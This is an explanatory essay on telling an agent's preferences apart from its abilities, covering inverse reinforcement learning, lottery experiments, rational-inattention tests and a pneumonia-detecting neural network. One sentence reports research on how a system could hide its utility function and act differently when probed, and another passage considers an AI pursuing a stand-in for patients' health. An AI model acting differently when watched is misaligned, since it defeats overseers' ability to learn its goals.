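In 1975, the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter raised another objection to household production theory. Shadow prices often depend on taste, although the theory uses them to explain behaviour without appealing to taste. They are independent of taste only if household technology has constant returns to scale (doubling the inputs doubles the output) and no joint production (no activity produces two valued things at once). For example, an hour of cooking may cost a parent $20 in lost wages and produce both a dinner and an hour with their child. The dinner effectively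 costs $5 for a parent who values the company at $15, and $20 for one who doesn't value it. The parents may cook equally well and earn the same wage, but their different tastes give dinner a different price.

The objection also applies to the music example. An hour of listening produces enjoyment now and skill for later. Stigler and Becker note that their account of addiction is in some ways a special case of this kind of joint production. The later skill is worth more to someone who will listen a lot, so how much a person likes music affects the shadow price of music.

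### Changing ability and payoffs

If the analyst raises the agent's chance at B by letting it practise, the agent's goals may change as well. Suppose the agent values both targets equally at first, but comes to value B twice as much as A by the time practice has raised its chance at B to 0.45. It then switches at 0.45, and the analyst infers a ratio of 2, which is correct for the practised agent but wrong for the original one.

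The analyst could pay a bonus for hitting B instead of changing the agent's ability. Suppose A is worth $1 to the agent and B is worth $2. At the original chances of 0.9 and 0.3, B and the bonus together have to be worth $3 to match A, so the agent is ready to switch when the bonus reaches $1. An analyst who knows the chances and the value of A can subtract the bonus from $3 and find that B is worth $2. But if the bonus makes the agent aim more carefully and raises its chance at B to 0.36, the total has to be only $2.50, and a bonus of 50 cents is enough. An analyst who still assumes a chance of 0.3 subtracts 50 cents from $3 and overestimates the value of B at $2.50. Experiments that change incentives have to allow for such effects on performance.

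With too little variation, the analyst may learn only a range for the ratio. If the analyst can't make the target large enough to raise the chance above 0.4, the agent never switches, so the ratio is at most 2.25. This doesn't show which target the agent prefers. If the analyst tries only chances of 0.4 and 0.6 and sees a switch between them, the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.25, which is enough to conclude that the agent prefers B.

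Varying both payoffs and ability can make up for the lack of a separate measure. Suppose the analyst knows neither the chances nor the values, and pays bonuses for hits on either target. For each size of target B, the analyst raises the bonus for hitting B until the agent is ready to switch to it.

| Target B | Bonus needed on B if A has no bonus | Bonus needed on B if A has a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
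| Original size | $1 | $4 |
| Enlarged | $0 | $2 |

With the original target, $3 more on B offsets $1 more on A, so the agent must be three times as likely to hit A. Since B needed a $1 bonus when A had none, B plus $1 is worth three times as much as A. With the enlarged target, $2 more on B offsets $1 more on A, and B needs no initial bonus, so B is worth twice as much as A. Both statements are true only if A is worth $1 and B is worth $2. The analyst has found both values and the ratio of the chances without watching where any shots landed. The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, that bonuses don't affect its aim, and that it multiplies chances by values.

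### Many goals and many environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) extends the switching method to agents that care about many things. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine learning term for inferring a reward function from behaviour. An agent moves among d states and receives a reward for arriving in each one. The experimenter sets the probability that each action leads to each state, then sees what the agent would do in every state.

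The experimenter first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The agent can stay in one state or move to another, so its choice shows which has the higher reward. The experimenter can compare many pairs at once, and each round eliminates half the remaining candidates.

Next, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of leading to the best state, the other state has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities, and can do this for every state at the same time.

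The number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. For a thousand states and an accuracy of one thousandth, about 30 experiments are enough, with ten used to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to find the odds.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the experimenter tries, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh treat such reward functions as the same incentives in different units. In the two-target example, the ratio of 2 is meaningful only because a miss has a reward of zero. Complete indifference also fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh require their method to be right only about agents that prefer some states to others.

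Real experimenters can rarely decide where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may also value another square, y, but less than x. If the experimenter rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then it must value y too.

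In a simulation with mazes of 10 by 10 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and inference method tested left an average error above 5. A proposed strategy for choosing a series of mazes is to pick, at each step, the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, which is provably close to the best possible strategy.

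*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity. In a related approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human acts in the same environment as a machine and can actively help it learn the reward function. The paper points out that ambiguity remains in this approach because that work considers only one environment.

Amin and Singh's result is reassuring about goals, but it avoids the problem of skill by assuming that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, however complicated. Under that assumption, an agent that can't find its way through a difficult maze may appear not to want what is at the end. The experimenter also sets the probabilities directly, and so doesn't need to measure the agent's ability. When we enlarge a target, by contrast, the new chance of a hit depends partly on the shooter, so we have to measure it.

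### Knowing how the agent weighs chances

The ratio of 2 also depends on the agent multiplying chance by value. If an agent squares each chance before multiplying, a switch at 0.45 means B is worth four times as much as A. If it takes the square root instead, B is worth about 1.4 times as much. Another agent might not care which target it hits and shoot at B whenever it has at least a 45 percent chance of hitting it. It would switch at the same point, so without knowing the rule, the analyst can't even conclude that the agent prefers B.

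Under weaker assumptions, an observer may be able to narrow down an agent's utility function without identifying it exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to a radar that adjusts its settings as it tracks a drone. The drone's manoeuvres serve as prices, and the radar's settings serve as purchases. By varying the manoeuvres, the drone's operator can test whether the radar is maximizing some utility function under a known constraint. The operator can't recover a single function, because any function that ranks the options the same way fits the radar's choices equally well. Krishnamurthy therefore estimates a set of functions and uses it to predict the radar's responses. The monograph also considers how a radar could hide its utility function from such tests, so an agent may not follow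 its usual rule when someone is probing it.

People often depart from the rule of multiplying chance by value. They tend to overvalue unlikely gains, such as by paying more than $2.50 for a 10 percent chance of $25, and to undervalue likely ones. These tendencies reverse for losses. People also tend to give losses more weight than gains, which economists call loss aversion. Prospect theory, the best-known account of this behaviour, attributes it to how people weigh probabilities and losses, and many economists treat these weights as part of people's preferences. But if people make these choices because lotteries are hard to evaluate, the choices reflect their skill.

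Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the risk and keeping the difficulty. A typical lottery had 100 boxes, 90 holding $25 and 10 empty, and paid the contents of one box drawn at random. Its "mirror" had the same boxes but paid their average, $22.50, for certain. Attitudes to risk should not affect how people value a mirror, so any valuation other than $22.50 is a mistake.

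In the main experiment, 184 people evaluated 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, mostly by choosing between each one and a series of rising sums. The tendency to overvalue some prospects and undervalue others was about 97 percent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also departed further from the average payout with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14 percent showed the usual pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists take for risk preferences consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are complex.

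In their comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) attribute that paper's results to a confusing experiment. They report that 75 percent of participants made errors on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Participants who made no errors mostly valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid, and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

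Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants in Oprea's data gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Confusion could also produce the apparent pattern. People who pick a random value between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too high for a prospect worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50, whether it is a lottery or a mirror. If the same people are confused by both, their errors on the two will be correlated.

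Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replies that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the *average* valuations of mirrors still differ from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lotteries remains. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. The reply shows that the mistakes weren't limited to people who failed the questions, but it doesn't rule out Simonsohn's explanation, because a minority who answered at random would shift the average in the same direction without changing the median. According to Simonsohn, 12.4 percent of the participants with no errors on the questions still gave incoherent answers.

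Later experiments support the critics. Simonsohn describes one by Wu in which people made simple choices between a sure sum and either a lottery or a mirror, so that random answers would not produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, using risky and riskless tasks. They emphasized that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and checked whether people had recognized this. They studied two related patterns, aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people change their choice between two gambles when the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. Both patterns were strong in the risky tasks, but much weaker in the riskless ones when people understood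 that there was no risk.

So the comparison with mirrors doesn't establish whether attitudes to risk are mistakes or tastes. It can't rule out mistakes, because people may make mistakes about risk that don't occur in riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues found that even careful comprehension checks missed many objectively poor choices. Giving two tasks the same numbers isn't enough to make them equally difficult, because people also have to understand both equally well.

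### Being wrong about one's own ability

Even if the agent multiplies chance by value, it can only use the chances it believes it has. Suppose it thinks its chance at B is half the true figure. As the analyst enlarges B, the agent switches to it only when it believes its chance is 0.45, at which point the true chance is 0.9. The analyst divides 0.9 by 0.9 and wrongly infers that the agent values the two targets equally. If the agent thought its chance was only a third of the true figure, it would never switch, and the analyst would conclude that it prefers A.

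An analyst can detect the error by offering bonuses. With the original target, the underconfident agent is indifferent between A and B when B has a $4 bonus and A has none, or when B has a $10 bonus and A has a $1 bonus. Since it takes $6 on B to offset $1 on A, the agent is acting as if it were six times as likely to hit A, although its true chance is only three times as high. With the enlarged target, the bonuses on B are $2 and $6, so it takes $4 to offset $1. Using these ratios, the earlier calculation gives the correct values of $1 for A and $2 for B. An analyst who relies on measured chances therefore needs the agent's beliefs to be accurate, but with enough variation in payoffs, the analyst can infer those beliefs too.

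Bellot and colleagues call an AI system "grounded" in an environment if it has accurate beliefs about what each decision leads to there. If a system is grounded and an observer knows its goal, the observer can predict its choices in that environment. Bellot and colleagues work out how much the observer can still predict when something changes.

In the medical example, the AI has to choose between treatments A and B for new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Among its current patients, 40 percent happen to have that blood pressure. Treatment B succeeds in all of them, and treatment A in half. But the data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. The AI may believe that B will succeed in anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and A in anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. So it may expect B's success rate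 to be up to 80 percentage points higher than A's or up to 40 points lower, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

Prediction becomes easier if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 80 percent of the current patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates. The AI would expect B to succeed in at least 80 percent of the new patients and A in at most 60 percent, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the AI in additional environments where its beliefs are accurate can narrow the range. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

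They also relax the assumptions that the AI's beliefs are accurate and that the observer knows its goal. Under both assumptions, the difference between B and A lies between −40 and 80 points. Allowing a modest error in the AI's beliefs widens this range to between −55 and 88. The AI may instead have learned to pursue a stand-in for patients' health. If the stand-in counts a healthy patient as healthy at least 90 percent of the time, the difference lies between −64 and 82 points. If the observer doesn't know how the stand-in relates to health, the difference can be anything from −100 to 100.

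Enlarging a target also changes the environment. An agent with accurate beliefs about the old target might believe almost anything about its chances at the new one, and the point at which it switches depends on that belief. The analyst could let the agent practise on each new target until its beliefs are accurate, but practice may change how much it values the target, so satisfying one condition may violate another.

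### When training changes goals and skills together

For AI systems, this conflict may be hard to avoid. An agent that rarely hits B rarely receives the reward for hitting it, so it has little chance to learn either how to hit B or to aim for it. If developers then train the agent until it hits B reliably, the same rewards that improve its aim may also make B more attractive to it. One can therefore object that "the same agent with more skill" does not exist. The analyst wants to know what the unskilled agent would choose if it could hit B reliably, but can test only an agent whose goals the training has also changed.

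The social theorist Jon Elster described something similar in people in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gave the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, without deciding to. He was mainly concerned with welfare. If people are content with very little because they have never had the chance of more, their contentment is poor evidence that they have enough.

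Suppose the agent first valued B at 2, but after many misses it values B at only 0.5. Even if the analyst enlarges the target until the agent's chance at B is 0.9, the agent still shoots at A. The analyst correctly concludes that the agent now prefers A, but this doesn't show that it would have preferred A if it had always been a good shot.

Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to a city may come to prefer it because they now know what living there is like, and that preference should last if they have to move back to the country. An adaptive preference would reverse after the move back. One could test an agent similarly by giving it a skill and later taking it away. If the value it places on an option that requires the skill rises and falls with the skill, its preference is probably adaptive.

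How much the objection matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. To predict the agent's next shot, it is enough to know what the agent values now, regardless of how it came to have those values. Predicting what a more skilled successor will do is harder, because the training that improves the agent's aim may also change its values. An analyst who combines the agent's present value for B, 0.5, with a future 0.9 chance of hitting it would expect the successor to keep shooting at A. But if the training also restores the value of B to 2, the successor will shoot at B.

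Unlike analysts of people, analysts of AI systems can stop an agent's training, copy it and give each copy a target of a different size. All the copies start with the same goals, so any difference in their choices is due to the targets. But a copy that can't learn may still act on its old beliefs about its chances of hitting the target, unless the analyst can tell it the new chances in a form it can use.

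## How changed incentives distinguish fixed limits from costly effort

Someone who does a task badly may be unable to do better, or may not think doing better is worth the effort. The poor result reveals a preference only in the second case, where the person prefers to save the effort.

One way to tell these cases apart is to raise the pay. In the target-shooting example, a bonus that made the agent aim more carefully caused errors because the analyst wanted to infer the agent's values and assumed that its skill was constant. Economists who study attention instead pay people for correct answers, so they know what people are trying to get and can use changes in accuracy to learn about their limits.

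In the capacity-constrained learning model, a person has a fixed set of feasible ways to gather information and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. In the costly learning model, better information takes time or concentration, and the person picks the way with the highest expected payoff after subtracting this cost. Dean and Neligh (2018) note in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* that a hard limit is a special case of costly learning in which the cost beyond some point is infinite. Evidence can therefore rule out a fixed limit without ruling out costly learning, but any evidence that rules out costly learning also rules out a fixed limit.

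Pay can affect behaviour even when the limit is fixed. Suppose a guard has to report which of two doors a visitor used, and visitors are equally likely to use either. If the guard watches the left door, they correctly report 90 percent of the visitors who use it and 60 percent of those who use the right door. Watching the right door reverses these figures. If a correct report pays $6 for the left door and $4 for the right, watching the left door earns $3.90 on average and watching the right earns $3.60. If the two payments are swapped, the guard should watch the right door instead. But if both payments double, both averages double, and the guard has no reason to switch doors. When all rewards change in the same proportion, a person with a fixed limit should do exactly as well as before.

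### What the analyst has to record

To test this, the analyst needs to know how often people take each action in each true state of the world, separately for each level of pay. Economists call this state-dependent stochastic choice data. The analyst doesn't observe what people looked at or what they believed.

In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, 52 people saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and had to say which colour was more common. The split was always 51 to 49, and each colour was equally likely to be the more common. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 "probability points", each worth a one percent chance of winning $40, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Each person answered 50 questions at each level of pay. The table gives the share of all answers at each level.

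| Points for a correct answer | Mostly blue, answered blue | Mostly blue, answered red | Mostly red, answered red | Mostly red, answered blue | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 95 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

### Looking for a switch that would have paid more

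Let Pᵢ(a, s) be the share of cases in problem i where the true state was s and the person took action a. Let uᵢ(a, s) be the utility of the reward for that action in that state. The analyst looks for changes in behaviour that would have raised the person's expected utility.

The weakest condition is called no improving action switches (NIAS). It requires that people make the best use of whatever they have learned. Whenever they took action a, no other action k would have done better on average:

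Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) uᵢ(a, s) ≥ Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) uᵢ(k, s)

In the 5-point problem, people who answered "blue" earned 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 points from those answers. Switching all of them to "red" would have earned only 0.20 × 5 = 1.00. The "red" answers also earned more than they would have if switched to "blue", so the data satisfy NIAS. Someone who could tell the colours apart but consistently mixed up the two buttons would violate it.

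The other conditions ask what would have happened if people had used the information from one problem in another. Define

V(i, j) = Σₐ maxₖ Σₛ Pⱼ(a, s) uᵢ(k, s)

This is the most a person could earn in problem i with the information revealed by their choices in problem j. It is a maximum because someone using that information in a new problem may want to respond to it differently.

No improving attention cycles (NIAC) requires that people could not have raised their *total* payoff by moving information around a cycle of problems:

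V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) + … + V(J, J) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 3) + … + V(J, 1)

Every way of learning appears once on each side, so the costs cancel. If the right-hand side were larger, people would have been working most carefully where care earned them least. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved that choices fit some model of costly learning exactly when they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC. NIAC resembles GARP, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) showed that it is equivalent to the Afriat inequalities having a solution with every λ equal.

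No improving switches (NIS) is the strictest of these conditions. It compares problems one pair at a time, and so doesn't allow a loss in one problem to offset a gain in another. For every i and j, including i = j,

Σₐ Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) uᵢ(a, s) ≥ V(i, j)

The left-hand side is what the person actually earned. When i = j, the inequality is NIAS. Adding the inequalities around any cycle gives NIAC, so data that satisfy NIS also satisfy NIAS and NIAC.

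These formulas become simpler when every correct answer pays the same reward r and a wrong one pays nothing. As long as NIAS holds, the expected payoff is r times accuracy. NIS then requires accuracy to be the same at every level of pay. If accuracy is p at a low reward r and q at a high reward R, NIAC requires rp + Rq ≥ rq + Rp, or (R − r)(q − p) ≥ 0, so accuracy must not fall as pay rises. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, prove the general version of this result. Accuracy that rises with pay rules out a fixed limit but not costly learning. If accuracy falls, as it does for the player who chokes in a final, neither model fits.

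### Why NIS is exactly a test for a fixed limit

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices satisfy NIS if and only if they could have come from someone who optimizes over one fixed set of feasible ways to learn.

If the feasible set is fixed, whatever the person did under one incentive was also feasible under every other. They would have done it in problem i if it earned more than what they did there, so no such improvement can exist.

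Conversely, suppose the data satisfy NIS. We can construct a feasible set from only the ways of learning revealed in the data, one for each problem. Under NIS, each earns at least as much in its own problem as any of the others would, so a person with this feasible set would have made the observed choices.

Choices don't fully reveal what a person learned. The guard may report "left" both when certain and when only fairly sure, and the data combine the two cases. The analyst therefore recovers the *least* informative way of learning that could have produced the choices. In the problem where the person used it, this is worth as much as the true one, because the person acted the same way whether certain or fairly sure. In other problems it is worth the same or less. A guard who could call the police when certain would benefit from keeping the two cases apart. So if switching the true ways of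 learning between problems wouldn't improve the person's results, switching the recovered ones wouldn't either, and a person with a fixed limit never fails the test because the choices hid some of what they learned.

The theorem requires the feasible set to be the same in every problem and the analyst to know how much each reward is worth to the person. These two assumptions make it possible for the data to contradict a fixed limit. The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that some feasible sets can explain any choices, because that finding relied on the analyst being free to invent a new feasible set for each choice.

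### The ball-counting experiment

In the 5-point problem, participants were right 67 percent of the time and earned 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 points per question. In the 40-point problem, they were right 71 percent of the time. That accuracy would have earned them 0.71 × 5 = 3.55 points per question in the 5-point problem, or 0.20 more. Under a fixed limit, they could have earned the extra points with no downside, so the data violate NIS.

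The opposite switch, using their accuracy from the 5-point problem in the 40-point problem, would have earned them 0.67 × 40 = 26.8 points instead of 28.4, a loss of 1.6. Both switches together would have lost them 1.4 points, so the data satisfy NIAC and are consistent with costly learning.

The same two numbers limit how large a reward participants needed for the extra accuracy to be worth the effort. They didn't make the effort for 0.20 points but did for 1.6, so they needed at least 0.20 points and at most 1.6. Any value in that range explains both choices.

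All six comparisons between a lower and a higher level of pay go in the same direction. The largest difference is between 5 and 95 points, where the switch would have raised the payoff by 8.6 percent of the maximum. Some individual differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 between 40 and 70 points), but if accuracy didn't depend on pay, differences this large taken together would occur less than one time in a hundred (p < 0.01).

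In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a model of a fixed limit in which people can take in only a certain number of bits of information about the true state, whatever the stakes. A bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. We can calculate from the shares in the table that participants' answers carried about 0.09 bits about the majority colour at 5 points and 0.19 bits at 95 points. If they had a fixed capacity, they used less than half of it at 5 points.

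These figures pool all participants, and individuals may differ. Dean and Neligh found that 81 percent of participants showed no significant violation of either NIAS or NIAC, so some form of costly learning fits most people individually.

### Tasks where pay helped and tasks where it didn't

Caplin and colleagues applied NIS to data from several earlier experiments. In each one, participants earned probability points for correctly identifying something on a screen.

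| Task | Joint p-value for NIS | Fixed limit rejected? | Largest gain from a switch, as a share of the maximum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common among 100 balls | below 0.01 | Yes | 8.6% |
| Whether three or four of seven equations are correct | 0.38 | No | 1.6% |
| Whether seven-sided or nine-sided shapes are more common | below 0.01 | Yes | about 7% |
| How many dots there are, from 38 to 42 | below 0.01 | Yes | 23.6% |
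| Whether an angle is 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees | 0.54 | No | about 2% |

The equations result is weak evidence for a fixed limit. Participants were right about 83 percent of the time when the reward was 5 points and 84 percent when it was 95 points, so they had little room to improve. The experiment also tested only those two reward levels.

In the shapes task, participants saw 24 polygons, some of them decoys with eight or ten sides. Overall, accuracy rose from 63 percent for 1 point to 69 percent for 16 points, then fell to 68 percent for 32. Small dips like this one mean the results also technically violate NIAC, though this dip is well within the range of chance (p = 0.21). The task's difficulty varied across participants. When one kind of shape outnumbered the other by six, accuracy was 72 percent for 1 point and 80 percent for 32. When the difference was only one, accuracy was 58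 percent for 1 point and 59 percent for 32, although it reached 63 percent at intermediate levels of pay. Caplin and colleagues rejected a fixed limit at every level of difficulty.

The dots and angles tasks come from Dewan and Neligh's experiment, in which 81 people did both at rewards from 1 to 100 points. The prize was $10 for some people and $20 for others. In the angles task, p was 0.53 for the $10 group and 0.86 for the $20 group, so neither result was evidence against a fixed limit. But each quarter of the reward range had only about 2,000 judgments, so the test could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

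In a revised version of their paper, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) suggest that pay has less effect on harder tasks, and that judging angles is an extreme case. The shapes task fits this pattern, but the comparison between dots and angles fits it less well. At the lowest quarter of rewards, participants earned an average of 6.18 points on the dots and 5.84 on the angles, so the angles were only slightly harder. With the accuracy they achieved at the highest quarter of rewards, they would have earned 9.25 on the dots but only 5.74 on the angles. A more likely explanation, which Caplin and colleagues also mention, is that people can check their answer on the dots by counting again. They have no similar way to check an angle judged by eye, so looking at it for longer doesn't help much.

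### Paying students just before a test

The distinction between inability and lack of effort also matters outside the laboratory. US students do much worse than students in Shanghai on international mathematics tests, which have no consequences for the students who take them. Commentators usually attribute the gap to what the students have learned. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) tested whether some students were not trying very hard.

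Tenth-grade students had 25 minutes to answer 25 questions from past international tests. Just before they started, some students picked at random received $25 in cash, or a similar amount in local currency in Shanghai, and lost $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. The students didn't know about the money in advance, so any improvement it caused had to come from effort during the test, not extra studying.

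According to the trial's registration by Gneezy (2018), 447 students took part in the US and 656 in Shanghai. Without pay, the US students averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. Pay substantially improved the US scores but not the Shanghai ones. In an earlier version of the study, with the same US students but fewer from Shanghai, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) estimated that pay raised US scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, depending on which student characteristics they controlled for.

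So the unpaid US students could have done better, and their scores understated what they knew. But the gain from payment was much smaller than the gap of about ten questions. Students might have tried even harder for more than $25, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much of the gap was due to effort. The US schools were also unrepresentative, because one was a selective boarding school and the other a public school with low and average performers.

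The earlier version also reports that many unpaid US students stopped answering towards the end of the test, and that pay raised the share of questions attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points. The share of attempted questions that students got right also rose, by about 4 points, so the paid students weren't just guessing more.

Gneezy and colleagues then used earlier exam results and other information to predict how each US student would score without pay. Students at all levels attempted more questions when they were paid, but only those with a predicted score above about 11 out of 25 scored much higher. The weaker students evidently cared about the money, since they tried more questions, but they didn't know enough to answer them correctly. The scores alone couldn't have shown that these students' feasible set included attempting the last questions but mostly excluded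 getting them right.

### When people don't respond to pay

If accuracy rises with pay, we know that the feasible set was not fixed or that learning was costly. If accuracy stays the same, there are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for what the person could have done:

- More effort wouldn't help, as may be true of judging angles. A better result was not feasible.
- More effort would help, but the person is already trying as hard as they can. A better result was not feasible, but a worse one was, so the effort is evidence that they care about doing well.
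- The person doesn't value the reward. A better result may have been feasible.
- The person values the reward, but the increase is too small to be worth the extra effort. Again, a better result may have been feasible.

The last possibility is easy to overlook. Suppose that counting the balls carefully would raise someone's accuracy by 20 percentage points, at a cost equal to 10 probability points. They will count only if a correct answer is worth more than 50 points. An experiment with rewards between 5 and 45 points would find the same accuracy throughout, and the person would satisfy NIS perfectly, even though they could have done better by counting. Some people seem to behave like this. About a quarter of the participants who responded to pay in Dewan and Neligh's dots task were best fitted by a model with a single fixed cost, in which accuracy jumps from one level to another.

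Analysts can often rule out some of these explanations with other evidence. In the angles task, the participants probably valued the reward, because the same people worked harder for the same rewards when counting dots. The remaining explanations are that effort doesn't help or doesn't help enough to be worth it. A much larger reward could help distinguish these, as could a time limit, since people who benefit from looking longer should do worse when they have to hurry.

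For the Shanghai students, the best explanation is that they were already trying hard. Even without pay, they kept answering questions until the end of the test, while US students increasingly left them blank. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the Shanghai students were at or near the best they could do. The test was hard enough to show improvement, since they still missed four or five questions on average. But the experiment can't rule out that the money meant little to them, because it found no behaviour in Shanghai that clearly changed when the students were paid.

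Group averages can also hide differences between people. Dewan and Neligh found that more than 85 percent of their participants behaved consistently with some cost of information, but only just over half did better for higher rewards. A fixed limit could describe many of the others well, even though the group clearly violated NIS on the dots. Conversely, a group's accuracy might stay the same because some people improve with higher stakes while others become nervous and do worse.

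A positive response is also hard to interpret. A person who does better for 95 points may not have been able to do as well for 5, because high stakes might make people more alert without any decision on their part, as danger does. If so, the more accurate way of seeing was not available to them at 5 points. A feasible set that grows with the stakes can therefore produce the same data as a fixed cost of effort. NIS correctly rejects a fixed limit in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish them.

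I find the effort explanation more convincing for counting balls or dots, because people with unlimited time can decide to count. The same is true of the students who went on to answer more questions. Involuntary alertness would be a more serious alternative in a task where people have only a fraction of a second to look.

### Why the value of the reward has to be known

The analyst needs to know what someone values to tell whether a switch would have improved their payoff. Suppose the guard watches the left door when a correct report pays $6 for the left door and $4 for the right. The employer then replaces the $4 with a free dinner, and the guard starts watching the right door.

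If the dinner is worth $4 to the guard, this violates NIS. Watching the left door was feasible before, and it would still earn the equivalent of $3.90, compared with $3.60 for the right. If the dinner is worth $8, watching the right door earns $5.40 and watching the left earns $5.10, so the guard's behaviour fits a fixed limit. The analyst can't tell which case holds without knowing how much the dinner is worth to the guard. An analyst who was sure of the fixed limit could use the same choice to infer that the dinner is worth at least $6.

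If the analyst allows any utility function, the test can never reject a fixed limit. Someone who doesn't care about any of the rewards gets the same utility whatever they do, so no switch can improve it, and their choices satisfy NIS however much their accuracy changes. The same problem arises with an indifferent consumer, who might buy anything. For this reason, Caplin and colleagues left out the rounds of the shapes task that paid nothing.

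Experimenters use probability points so they don't have to guess how people value different amounts of money. Someone might not value winning $40 eight times as much as winning $5. But if people maximize expected utility, a 40 percent chance of a prize is worth eight times as much to them as a 5 percent chance of the same prize. On a scale where the prize is worth 100 and no prize is worth 0, each probability point is worth 1.

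This assumes that people weigh probabilities in proportion. Since they tend to overvalue small chances, 5 points may be worth more to them than the formula implies. This doesn't affect the test for a fixed limit in the experiments above. Being right more often is better whatever a correct answer is worth, so under a fixed limit, accuracy should still be the same at every reward level. The test for costly learning also holds as long as people prefer more points to fewer. But the estimated cost of the extra effort depends on the exact values. If 5 points were worth 10 to the participants in the ball experiment, they would have passed up an improvement worth 0.40 rather than 0.20, and the lowest possible cost of the extra accuracy would double.

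The theorem applies to any chooser whose rewards the analyst knows. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) used the same test on a neural network in *Modeling machine learning*.

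## Testing whether a trained neural network has a fixed feasible set

The developer of a neural network writes the training objective into the code and can change it between runs, so an analyst doesn't have to guess what a reward is worth, the way experimenters must with people. In *Modeling machine learning*, Caplin and colleagues used this to test whether a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays learns as if choosing from a fixed feasible set.

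### One network, three objectives

The researchers tested CheXNeXt, an influential system for detecting chest diseases, and restricted it to pneumonia. Of their 112,120 X-rays, 1.27 percent had a pneumonia label. Software had produced the labels, and the researchers treated them as correct.

For each X-ray, the network gives a confidence score a between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the average loss, which is higher the worse the scores are. The loss on one X-ray is

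- −β log a if the X-ray shows pneumonia
- −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it doesn't

The researchers set the pneumonia weight, β, to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so that an error on a pneumonia X-ray counted 2.3, 9 and 99 times as much as an equally large error on any other X-ray. CheXNeXt's developers had used about 0.99 because pneumonia is so rare that a network can be right almost every time by never reporting it.

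Training results vary by chance, so Caplin and colleagues trained the network between 400 and 500 times at each weight, which took about 1,800 hours of computing. For each X-ray, they then averaged the scores from 96 networks that had not trained on it.

### Turning scores back into probabilities

A high pneumonia weight makes it worthwhile to exaggerate. Suppose that, given everything the network has learned to see in an X-ray, the chance of pneumonia is γ. The expected loss is −βγ log a − (1 − β)(1 − γ) log(1 − a), which is lowest when

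a/(1 − a) = β/(1 − β) × γ/(1 − γ)

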